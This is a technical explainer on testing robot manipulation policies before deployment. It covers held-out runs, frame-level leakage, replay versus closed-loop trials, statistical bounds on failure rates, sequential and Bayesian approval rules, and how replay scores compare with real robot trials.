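# Testing an improved robot policy on held-out sequences of states before deployment

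## What is tested, and what "held out" means

A robot policy is a learned rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Developers usually train a policy more than once, by recording more demonstrations or letting the robot practise, and each new version may be better or worse than the one in use. Before releasing a new version, they want evidence of how it will behave in situations outside its training. This evidence usually comes from held-out data, which consists of recorded runs or starting situations that the developers kept out of training.

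The running example is a small, low-cost robot arm that Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, taught to pick up a green felt ball lying near two red ones and drop it in a basket. An operator steered the arm through the task 225 times, with the balls in new positions each time. Two cameras, one in front of the table and one on the gripper, recorded each demonstration at 30 frames a second. Demonstrations lasted 17 seconds, or 514 frames, on average. The policy is a neural network that learned from these recordings to turn two camera pictures and six joint positions into six new joint targets.

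The *state* is the whole situation of the arm and its surroundings at one moment, including the positions of the balls and the light in the room. The policy usually receives only part of the state, through the sensors. For example, the sensors may not detect a ball hidden behind the gripper, but the ball's position is still part of the state. The states of one run, in order, form a *sequence*, which roboticists also call a trajectory. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a policy as a function that assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions.

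Training on more demonstrations can change a policy a great deal. Networks of one type, ACT, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after learning from 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after learning from 100. If the 12-demonstration version were in use, it would be the *current policy*, and the 100-demonstration version, being considered for release, would be the *candidate policy*. A candidate can also be trained on the robot's own practice. In *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a policy attempt tasks in a simulator that marked each attempt as a success or a failure, then retrained the policy on those attempts. The retrained policy generated the next round of attempts, so a bad update could also harm later training.

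### Why a score on training data misleads

The easiest number to get is the training loss, which measures how badly the network reproduces the demonstrator's actions on the recordings it learned from. A large network can push this close to zero by memorising the recordings. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, scored the finished ball-picking policies on 12 demonstrations that had been in every training set. The versions trained only on those 12 fitted them almost perfectly but did worst on the arm. Across the ACT versions, a higher loss on these demonstrations went with *more* success (a rank correlation of +0.86, where +1 means identical order), so a developer who picked the version with the lowest training loss would have picked one of the least successful.

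In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a policy controlling a real cup-grasping arm had memorised its training motions. They trained it on 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 cup positions, and then put the cup between those positions. The arm reproduced one of the recorded motions almost exactly instead of making an in-between motion, and it did so even when shown a picture of a cat or a dog. He and colleagues think this is a good strategy when demonstrations are scarce, and they may be right, since a motion recorded for a nearby cup is often close enough. But the training score doesn't show how far the cup can be from a recorded position before the motion fails.

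Held-out data are not much help if they are near-copies of the training data. LIBERO, the most widely used simulated benchmark for robot policies that follow language instructions, tests models on their training tasks with the objects shifted by barely visible amounts. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects further. On one group of tasks, two of three models that had scored above 90% fell to zero, and the third fell to 38%. When they removed the bottle that the arm was supposed to fetch, the arm still reached for the bottle's old position and closed its gripper on nothing. *RageVLA* (2026) reports the same collapse in newer strong models. It also reports that training a policy with every object at a random position and orientation partly remedied the problem, as performance then fell far more slowly as objects moved.

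### Training, choosing and testing

Developers use data to train policies, to choose among the trained versions, and to estimate how good the chosen version is. Training data cannot double as test data, and neither, less obviously, can the data that guided the choice. Suppose ten candidates each have a true success rate of 50%, and a developer gives each of them ten trials. By luck alone, the best of the ten will average between seven and eight successes. The developer then releases that one as a policy that works more than 70% of the time, although its success rate in new trials would average 50%.

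For a release decision, *held-out data* are sequences or starting states that were used neither to train the candidate nor to choose it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires development data, internal test data and verification data. The development team uses the internal test data to judge whether a model is fit for release, and only then is the model tested on the verification data. The developers must not know what the verification data contain, because if they know of a particular failure, they can find a model that avoids that case but still fails on others of the same kind.

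A robot that learns by trial and error has no fixed dataset to divide. Imrie and colleagues, who adapt the guidance to such robots, instead divide the plans for generating situations into a training plan, an internal test plan, and a verification plan that a separate team writes and keeps from the developers. Wang and colleagues similarly drew 200 new starting placements of objects in each round to decide whether the candidate should replace its parent, and they kept another 1,000 for a final measurement that influenced no decisions. They also estimated that training on the benchmark's test placements had raised one published policy's success rate by 16.8 percentage points, about a fifth of its reported score.

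The separation can also weaken gradually. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build perception software for cars, one participant blamed constant re-splitting of the data, which eventually leaves no part of it unseen.

### Whole runs, not single frames

At 30 frames a second, the arm hardly moves between neighbouring frames of a ball-picking run, the ball stays where it was, and the right action is nearly the same. If a developer pooled all the frames of the 225 demonstrations and set aside a ninth at random, about 99 in 100 of the held-out frames would have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A network that had only memorised its training frames would therefore pass this test easily.

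Engineers call this leakage, and it happens in practice. Another participant in the car study had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, measured the effect on frames from an animated film, using networks that separate the colour of surfaces from their shading. Splitting by frames instead of by whole scenes raised the test scores of three networks by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels, or roughly a third less squared error. With longer training, the inflation passed 10 decibels, a more than tenfold difference in squared error. The size of the effect may differ for robot recordings, but the mechanism should be the same.

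Holding out complete runs prevents frames from the same run from appearing in both the training and test data. Cowling held out 25 whole demonstrations, and the scoring program will not run if any of them is in a model's training set. *VOMMI* (2026), a study of robots that move about while handling objects, keeps 75 of its 500 complete recordings per task out of both fitting and model selection. The size of a held-out set is also better measured in runs than in frames. Cowling's 13,372 held-out frames come from 25 runs, each with a different starting layout. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) notes that in its own robot data, similar frames within one recording lower the effective sample size even when there is no leakage.

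Even when whole runs are held out, they can share too much with the training set. Cowling recorded the demonstrations in nine batches under slightly different lighting and drew the held-out runs from all nine, so the training set included more than twenty runs from the same batch as each held-out run. The trials on the arm took place in dimmer light. One group of policies got the arm moving in 2 of 50 trials in the dim room and in 16 of 50 under brighter lamps. Held-out runs recorded under the training conditions could not have revealed that sensitivity. Holding out an entire batch would have been a stricter test, but it still would not have tested the policies in a darker room.

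### The policy's actions change its later inputs

Testing a robot policy requires unseen pictures, as testing an image classifier does, but a robot's actions, unlike a classifier's labels, affect which pictures come next. If the ball-picking arm drifts two centimetres to the left, the wrist camera moves with it, and the next picture may be one that no demonstration contains. The policy's next action is then less reliable, and small errors can compound.

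A formula makes the difference exact. The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* builds the probability of a sequence step by step. With the policy's choice of action written out, it is

P(sequence) = b(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

Here b gives the probability of each starting state, π is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and T describes how the world responds. The policy's actions affect every state after the first, so only the starting state has the same distribution whichever policy is running. A recorded demonstration is therefore a sample of what happens when the demonstrator controls the arm. A held-out starting state is a fair test of any policy that is then run from it.

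This gives two different tests. In a *replay test*, the developer feeds the candidate a recorded sequence and compares the action it proposes at each step with the one the demonstrator took. The robot doesn't carry out the proposals, and the next input always comes from the recording. In a *closed-loop trial*, the policy acts, and its actions determine the next states. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, describe the replay score as a stand-in for the closed-loop result, useful insofar as it ranks policies in the same order. A replay is easier to run because it needs no robot, while every real trial takes minutes of someone's attention and a reset by hand. In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn by practice, an operator lays out the objects for each of 50 held-out starting states, and every policy being compared runs from the same layout.

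The ball-picking arm shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. One group of policies left the arm in its rest pose in 96% of closed-loop trials. Replaying held-out demonstrations could not reproduce this failure, because the human operator always moved eventually. Keeping still even helped a policy's replay score slightly, because it is the correct action during the pause at the start of the recordings, before the operator first moves.

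### A successful run can be unsafe

Cowling counted a trial as a success if the green ball was in the basket within 30 seconds. This rule doesn't account for damage, so an arm that swept a glass off the table on its way to the basket would still succeed, while an arm that never left its rest pose would fail every time even though it broke nothing.

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case unsafe success. In its opening example, the robot is told to move a coffee can that a bottle is leaning against onto a plate. The robot moves the can, the bottle falls, and a conventional checker records a success because the can is on the plate. Across 97 simulated tasks, about 71% of successful runs were unsafe. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary work, because Luo and colleagues built each task to have a direct but dangerous route to the goal. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and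 colleagues, 2026) found violations in 6 to 21% of successful runs in simulated household tasks. Its policies were pretrained, then trained further on those tasks using only safe demonstrations.

Inaction distorts the safety score in the other direction. Peng and colleagues also tested policies without any training on their tasks. These kept the safety rules in 78 to 83% of runs while completing fewer than 2% of the tasks, and much of that safety came from runs in which the arm never touched a relevant object. They therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

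violations per run = share of runs in which the robot engages × violations per engaged run

Training raised engagement and lowered the rate of violations per engaged run. For the policy π0.5, engagement rose from 41% to 84% of runs and violations per engaged run fell from 54% to 21%, so the overall violation rate fell from 22% to 17.5%. For another policy, SmolVLA, the overall rate rose from 17% to 37%, even though its rate per engaged run also fell. An update can thus make a robot more capable and safer per engaged run, yet still lead to more accidents per day because the robot engages more often.

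Failures are not generally harmless either. *SafeManip* (2026) compared how often runs went wrong per safety-relevant event, and the rate for failed runs was between 1.7 and 7 times that for successful ones. A success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that fails by fumbling from one that fails by standing still, although the risks differ.

### The question for the evidence

Before release, a developer needs to know how often the candidate will do harm in use. *Policy Validation* gives each sequence the value 1 if harm occurs in it and 0 if not, and takes the average over the sequences that the policy would produce. This average depends on the *deployment distribution*, which is how often each situation will occur once the policy is in use. For the arm, a situation includes where people leave the balls, how bright the room is, and what else is on the table.

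The same policy can pass when tested on one distribution of starting states and fail on another. Imrie and colleagues trained a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials from random starting positions, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and averaged 15.9 steps in the zones. When the verification team started it close to an obstacle, it missed both requirements, as success fell to 57.6% and time in the zones rose to 23.5 steps. Whether that matters depends on how often a real vehicle would start beside an obstacle, which trials from random positions cannot determine.

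Deployment conditions can also change unintentionally. *Mulligan* cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After an unrelated change to the laboratory, it succeeded in none of 8 trials from identical starting positions.

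## How much confidence a number of test runs gives

Suppose the ball-picking arm runs from 200 held-out starting states and never knocks anything off the table. Its observed rate of unsafe runs is zero, but its true rate may be higher. A policy that knocks something off the table in one run out of 500, on average, would still get through 200 runs without an accident about two times in three. However, 200 clean runs do limit how high the true rate can plausibly be.

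### Runs without a failure

Let p be the probability that a run is unsafe, and suppose that p is the same for every run and that no run affects the outcome of another. The chance that n runs all end safely is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy does no harm in n independent test runs, a developer can state with 95% confidence that its true rate of harm is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because a policy with a higher rate would produce n clean runs less than one time in twenty. For 10 runs the bound is about 26%, so ten clean runs cannot rule out a policy that does harm one time in four. For 200 runs it is about 1.5%. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Halving the bound then takes about twice as many runs, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 clean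 runs.

The 95% means that the method has at most a 5% chance of producing a bound below a policy's true rate, however good or bad the policy is. It is not the probability that the policy just tested is within its bound, which also depends on how common bad policies are among those that reach testing.

### Runs with failures

The same reasoning works when k of the n runs fail. The upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time, which is the p that solves

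Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to place j failures among n runs. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula. Clopper and Pearson published this exact method in 1934, and statistical software solves it as the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. It gives these upper bounds on the failure rate:

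| Runs | No failures | 1 failure | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 61% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 15% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.026% |

For a two-sided 95% interval, the developer allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The ball-picking policy succeeded in 37 of 40 trials, but its 95% interval is still wide, from 80% to 98%. The margin-of-error formula used in opinion polls is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. It is useless when there are no failures, because it gives a margin of zero even after only ten runs.

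The exact bound is slightly too cautious because failures are counted in whole numbers. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) correct this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before solving for the bound. This makes the bound as tight as it can be, but two teams with identical results would report slightly different bounds.

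A developer with a fixed requirement can calculate how many runs are needed to show that a policy meets it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings the tester cannot inspect, does this for a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. With no failures, 45 runs are enough. One failure raises the number to 77, ten failures to 306, and a hundred to 2,275. The last figure is so high because the observed failure rate is 4.4%, which takes a lot of data to distinguish from 5%. A mediocre policy therefore takes more runs to test than a very good one, which passes quickly, or a very bad one, which fails quickly.

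### What the bound assumes

The bound applies only to the distribution the starting states came from. GS and colleagues ran a simulated robot 10,000 times on a task of reaching a goal while avoiding hazards. It failed in 2.9% of runs, and the upper bound on its failure rate was 3.3%. When they added random noise to its sensor readings, scaled to 5% of each reading's range, the same policy failed in 39% of runs. Both results are valid for the conditions they were measured under, but another 10,000 runs without noise would have tightened the 3.3% bound without showing how often the policy fails with noise. More generally, adding runs can't reveal failures in situations the test leaves out.

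The runs must also be independent. Vincent and colleagues give an example where they aren't, in which the sun sets during testing and the light changes from one run to the next. Reusing starting states can also make runs dependent, though less obviously. In the towel-folding experiment in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), each policy ran ten times from each of five starting layouts. These fifty runs are good evidence about those five layouts, but they sample only five of the layouts a robot might meet. If the layout alone decided whether a run failed, fifty runs without a failure would give only as much evidence as five, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 45% instead of 5.8%. Real cases fall between these extremes, and using a different layout for each of the fifty runs would avoid the problem.

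The developer must also finalize the policy before drawing the test runs. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) states this condition in the proof of its bounds. If a developer retrains the policy to correct a failure seen in 200 runs and then tests it on the same 200 states, a result with no failures does not support a 1.5% bound on the failure rate, because those states are no longer held out.

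Picking the best of ten candidates makes the bound too optimistic, just as it inflates a success rate. If each candidate has a true failure rate of 1.5%, the chance that at least one completes its own 200 runs without a failure is about 40%. The problem grows when the same team tests and releases updates month after month. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing a test plan before the first run that states the number of runs and the rule for drawing starting conditions. A plan also prevents a tester from continuing until the results look good enough.

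### Comparing the candidate with the current policy

A developer with a policy already in use mostly wants to know whether the candidate is better. The most economical way to find out is to run both from the same starting states. Suppose that on 150 of 200 states the two policies get the same result. On 30 states the candidate succeeds where the current policy failed, and on the other 20 it fails where the current policy succeeded. The gain is (30 − 20)/200, or 5 percentage points. Only the 50 states with different results affect its standard error, which is

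√(30 + 20 − (30 − 20)²/200) / 200 ≈ 3.5 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −2 to +12 points, so the candidate may well be no better. If the policies were equally good, each of the 50 differing states would be equally likely to favor either one, and an exact calculation shows that 30 or more would favor the candidate about 10% of the time. If the true rates of new successes and new failures were 15% and 10%, as in this sample, a test would need nearly 800 states to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the gain.

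Without matched states, the comparison would be even weaker. If the developer measured success rates of 60% and 65% on separate sets of 200 states, the standard error of the difference would be 4.8 points. In this example, matching the states gives the same precision as almost twice as many unmatched runs, because a hard layout lowers both policies' results and cancels out of the difference. Matching takes no extra work in a simulator, and Clement and colleagues start every controller they compare from identical states. On a real table, someone has to rebuild each layout by hand.

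The 20 newly failed states are regressions that the average gain hides, though some may be due to chance. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, and nobody can put a ball back in exactly the same place, so even the current policy would fail on some states where it had succeeded before. Running the current policy twice from each state shows how many such reversals to expect when the policy has not changed.

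### Stopping a test early

Checking the results of real robot trials as they come in, and stopping as soon as one policy is clearly ahead, raises the false positive rate of an ordinary statistical test. If a test has a 5% chance of a false positive after 50 trials, also checking after 20, 30 and 40 creates more chances for one. Snyder and colleagues simulated this practice with Barnard's test, a standard way of comparing two success rates, and the false positive rate rose above the permitted 5%. Adding trials to a finished test because its result was unclear also raises the false positive rate.

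A sequential test keeps the total error at 5% however often the developer looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets on the candidate. The bettor starts with X = 1, and after each pair of runs the program updates X:

new X = old X × (1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ is the candidate's score in the latest run and r₀ is the current policy's, both between 0 and 1. The stake ξ, also between 0 and 1, may depend on earlier runs but not on the pair of scores being bet on. Testing stops, and the candidate counts as better, once X reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. For α = 5%, this threshold is 20. If the candidate is no better than the current policy, the bets are at best fair and X does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that X *ever* reaches 20 to 5%.

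With a constant stake of 0.5, X is multiplied by 1.5 when only the candidate succeeds in a pair, halves when only the current policy succeeds, and stays the same when both succeed or both fail. The test would end if only the candidate succeeded in eight pairs in a row. If only the candidate succeeded in 30 pairs and only the current policy in 20, even the best constant stake, 0.2, would leave X at only about 2.7 after the last run.

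Snyder and colleagues applied the test to data from an earlier study of robots doing household and workshop tasks. That study compared a policy pretrained on many tasks with one trained from scratch on a single task. It used 200 runs per policy on each of five simulated tasks and 50 on each of five real ones. The table shows how many runs each method would have needed in total. STEP is the group's 2025 sequential test, which accepts only success-or-failure results. Partial credit means scoring a run by how many steps of the task the robot completed.

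| | Fixed number of runs | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

N-SCORE with partial credit saved 70% of the simulated runs and 43% of the real ones. Most of its advantage over STEP came from the partial credit. When runs were scored only as success or failure, N-SCORE needed 1,488 simulated runs, more than STEP. STEP and N-SCORE with partial credit each left one simulated task undecided. Of the five real tasks, STEP left three undecided and N-SCORE with partial credit left one.

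Early stopping saves the most runs when the policies' success rates differ widely. In the towel-folding experiment, where the success rates were 56% and 92%, a decision with STEP took 19 to 23 runs per policy instead of 50. When two other policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of runs, 100 runs each were not enough to decide between them.

The savings are less helpful for safety than they look. Partial credit measures progress on the task, and a candidate can make more progress on average while knocking over just as many glasses. A developer can score each run as safe or unsafe, but if unsafe runs are rare, nearly every pair is a tie and X hardly changes.

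### A Bayesian rule for approval

In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) ask directly how probable it is that a policy is good enough. Their test case is a simulated vehicle that must land itself safely in at least 95% of runs. A landing is safe only if the vehicle's position, vertical and horizontal speeds, and pitch are all within limits and both legs touch the ground.

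The calculation starts with every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After S safe landings and F unsafe ones, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F. The share of this distribution above a 95% success rate is the probability that the controller meets the requirement. The rule approves the controller if this probability reaches 95% and rejects it if it drops to 5%. Otherwise, testing continues. No decision is possible before 30 runs, and testing ends at 100.

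Jiang and Yang contrast 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200. Both are 100% success rates, but under their rule the probability of meeting the required 95% success rate is 43% for the first record and more than 99.99% for the second. If no run fails, their rule approves the policy after 58 runs. The zero-failure bound needs 59 runs to support the same requirement, so the two approaches nearly agree here.

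The paper applies the rule to twelve controllers, ten from different stages of one training run and two from another. The rule rejected nine, approved one and left two undecided. One of the undecided controllers landed safely in 95.7% of runs. A developer who just compared that figure with the 95% requirement would have approved it, but the calculated probability that its true success rate met the requirement was only 57%. The paper reports the one approval at run 74, which does not fit the stated rule, because a controller with no failures would pass at run 58 and one with a single failure could not pass before run 92.

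The number of clean runs needed for approval depends on the starting assumption. A developer who thinks candidates are usually good might start as though 18 safe landings had already happened, and would then approve after 40 clean runs instead of 58. That may be reasonable for a small update to a reliable policy, but it also lets the developer make the test easier to pass.

Checking after every run affects the error rate here too. The stated rule has about an 8% chance of approving a controller whose true success rate is just under 95% at some point in the 100 runs. The rule's 95% threshold refers to the probability after seeing the data, not to how often the rule errs on borderline controllers, so the two figures are consistent. Jiang and Yang leave measuring the actual rate of false approvals to future work.

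### Separate bounds for separate failures

A single pass rate can hide which requirement a policy fails. GS and colleagues therefore calculate separate upper bounds on the rate of task failures, the rate of unsafe runs and the combined rate of runs with either problem. A run is unsafe if its total safety penalty exceeds a set limit. A policy passes only if the upper bound on the combined rate is at most 5%.

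One policy for a simulated four-legged robot had a bound of 1.8% for task failure and 99.9% for unsafe behaviour, so it would have passed a test of the task alone. A policy trained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour had bounds of 1.0% and 0.04%, and passed. For a simulated car, the policy trained with the penalty had bounds of 2.0% for task failure and 3.4% for unsafe behaviour. Both were below the limit, but the policy failed because the bound for the two together was 5.1%.

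The more bounds a developer calculates, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. GS and colleagues test each policy under nine levels of noise and permit a total error of 10%, so they allow each level a ninth of that. This is called a Bonferroni correction, and it works even if the results are related. A developer who wants 95% confidence that bounds on five kinds of harm all hold needs 99% confidence in each. After 200 clean runs, this raises each bound modestly, from 1.5% to 2.3%.

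GS and colleagues also bound averages, such as the mean safety penalty per run, using Hoeffding's inequality. For n runs whose scores lie between a and b, with permitted error δ, the margin is

(b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The formula assumes little about the scores, but the margin grows with their possible range. For the goal-reaching robot, the upper bound on the mean penalty was informative (44, against a measured mean of 29), but the lower bound on the mean reward was too loose to be (−278, against a measured mean of 22). The formula also gives a wider margin than necessary for yes-or-no outcomes. Clement and colleagues use a two-sided version with 3,000 runs and get a margin of 2.5 percentage points, whereas an exact binomial bound would put the failure rate at no more than 0.1% if none of the 3,000 runs failed.

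Even a precise bound depends on how an unsafe run is defined. GS and colleagues recalculated the results of the goal-reaching policy with a penalty budget of 25 instead of 100. The bound on the combined failure rate, averaged over nine settings with small disturbances, rose from 3.3% to 47.5%. The policy and the type of disturbance were the same in both calculations.

### Failures too rare to count

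Some failures matter even if they are very rare. If 1,000 robot arms each make 100 pick-ups a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means ten accidents a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes two minutes, including the reset, one operator would need about six months to run them.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies this argument to self-driving cars. It treats each mile as a trial and writes the zero-failure formula as C = 1 − Rⁿ, where R is the probability of a mile without a failure, n is the number of miles and C is the confidence. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred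 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet covered roughly 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Those 275 million miles would be enough only if no one died during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. They concluded that test driving alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe with respect to deaths and injuries, and that some uncertainty may remain even with better methods.

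A test lasting 12.5 years also conflicts with the assumption of a fixed policy. The developer would replace the software many times, and the count would start again with each version unless there was reason to think the old miles still applied. The same goes for a robot arm that gets a new policy every month. Estimates from logged data can reuse old runs, but only under further assumptions about how the two policies differ.

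A developer could instead count milder failures, because they are more common. Human drivers had about 70 reported injuries for every death, and a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate below theirs. But to infer a death rate from the injury rate, the developer must assume that the ratio of injuries to deaths is the same for the new system as for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock point out that self-driving cars may bring new kinds of serious crash, such as those caused by cyberattacks, and these could change the ratio.

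Small tests can miss even a large change in the rate of a rare failure. Suppose an update raises the rate of a severe failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A test of 200 runs would still show no such failure 82% of the time, and comparing the two policies on the same starting states would usually show no difference.

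## Replaying recorded sequences the policy was not trained on

Replay tests are quick. Cowling scored each ACT policy on the held-out demonstrations in about three minutes on one graphics card, whereas 200 trials on the arm would take an operator nearly three hours. If replay scores predicted success on the robot, developers could skip most of those trials. Several groups have compared replay scores with results on the robot, and the scores predict some differences between policies well and others not at all.

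### How the test works

The tester sets up the candidate policy exactly as it would run on the robot and feeds it one frame of a held-out demonstration. The policy outputs a *chunk*, a list of joint targets for the next few seconds or less. A program compares these with the targets the operator gave in the recording, logs the differences, discards the chunk and feeds in the next recorded frame.

Cowling's *action error* is the average size of these differences:

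action error = Σ |proposed target − operator's target| / (N · H · J)

The sum runs over N frames, J joints and the H steps of each chunk that the robot would execute before predicting again. The recordings store arm joints in degrees and the gripper on a scale from 0 to 100, so an action error of 5 means a typical joint target is off by about five degrees.

Two policies can have the same average error even if one is five degrees off throughout and the other is nearly exact until it closes the gripper beside the ball. The average also counts an error towards a glass the same as an error away from it. If the operator could reasonably have passed an obstacle on either side, a policy that takes the side the operator didn't gets a large error for a good action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this last problem as one reason low error on recordings may not predict success.

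The score also depends on H, because predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. ACT's error covers 100 steps (3.3 seconds) and Diffusion Policy's covers 24 (0.8 seconds), so part of any difference between their scores comes from their different values of H.

### Why the loss can rise while the actions improve

Developers often look at the *validation loss*, which is the training loss computed on held-out data, instead of the error in the predicted actions. ACT's loss is itself an error in the actions, so the two measures roughly agree. They don't agree for diffusion and flow-matching policies, because the loss doesn't directly measure the error in the actions.

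A diffusion policy learns to predict the random noise added to a demonstrated chunk of actions. A flow-matching policy, such as SmolVLA or π0.5, learns the direction from the noisy chunk back to the clean one. The amount of noise varies from almost none to almost total during training, and the loss averages over all these levels. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps, and only the finished chunk moves the arm. The loss therefore measures the error in individual denoising predictions, while the action error measures the error in the finished chunk.

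During Cowling's training runs, Diffusion Policy's validation loss rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its value at the first saved version. Over the same period, its action error stayed roughly constant in runs with few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% in runs with 200. SmolVLA's loss rose two- to threefold while its action error fell by up to 12%.

Cowling's explanation builds on He and colleagues' finding that diffusion policies memorise their training motions. After long training, a network pulls any noisy action chunk strongly towards a memorised motion. The right chunk for an unseen frame isn't among those motions, so many single denoising steps move the chunk strongly towards the wrong one, and the loss rises. But the full series of steps ends at a memorised motion that suits the situation, and the match improves with training. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended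 every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run a tenth of the way through, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

### How small errors compound

Even an accurate action error describes the policy only in situations that the operator reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how much worse things can get when the policy is in control, a result they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose that a policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits, and that each step of a run costs between 0 and 1. Then over T steps

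cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

One factor of T is there because a longer run has more chances for an error. The other is there because an early error can spoil all the steps after it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and if the policy is completely lost from then on, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected number of lost steps is

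Σ (t = 1 to T) ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ · (T − t + 1)

A policy that errs once in 1,000 steps averages 0.5 errors per run when replayed on 500-step runs, about the length of a ball-picking demonstration. That looks excellent. In closed-loop running, if the policy never recovers from an error, 39% of runs contain an error and the average run loses 107 steps, more than 200 times the number of errors in the replay. The T²ε bound for this case is 250. If the task takes twice as long, the replay shows one error per run, but the average closed-loop loss grows to 368 steps.

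This is the worst case, and most robots can recover from some mistakes. Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound for when they can. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the policy's extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 10, that is 5 steps in the example. However, ε in this bound is the error rate on the states that *the policy itself* reaches, which replaying demonstrations doesn't measure. A policy with the same replay score could therefore lose an average of 5 steps or 107, depending on how it behaves after it has gone slightly wrong.

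The gap between replay and deployment widens when people share the robot's workspace. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a paper on robots that offer help unasked, points out that a replay also keeps the person's behaviour fixed. If the robot fetches the wrong tool, the recorded person does not react as a real person would.

Experiments on a UR5, an industrial arm, fit the theory. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a better way of representing actions reduced the prediction error, but the arm still drifted off course or stalled when it ran on its own predictions, as it did with every other policy in the study.

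### Replay scores against 930 real trials

Cowling's study is the most direct test of whether replay predicts what a real arm does. It covers 82 networks from four policy families: ACT and Diffusion Policy, which learned only from the ball-picking demonstrations, and SmolVLA and π0.5, which developers had pretrained on data from other robots. The training sets held 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. At most sizes, Cowling trained several networks that differed only in their *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Cowling then replayed the 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 trials on the arm, which started from ten standard placements of the balls.

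Within each family, networks with a lower action error tended to succeed more often. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a higher success rate. It has a separate row for the Diffusion Policy networks that Cowling trained on demonstrations with the idle opening seconds cut off.

| Policy | Networks | Action error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among networks with the same demonstrations |
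|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

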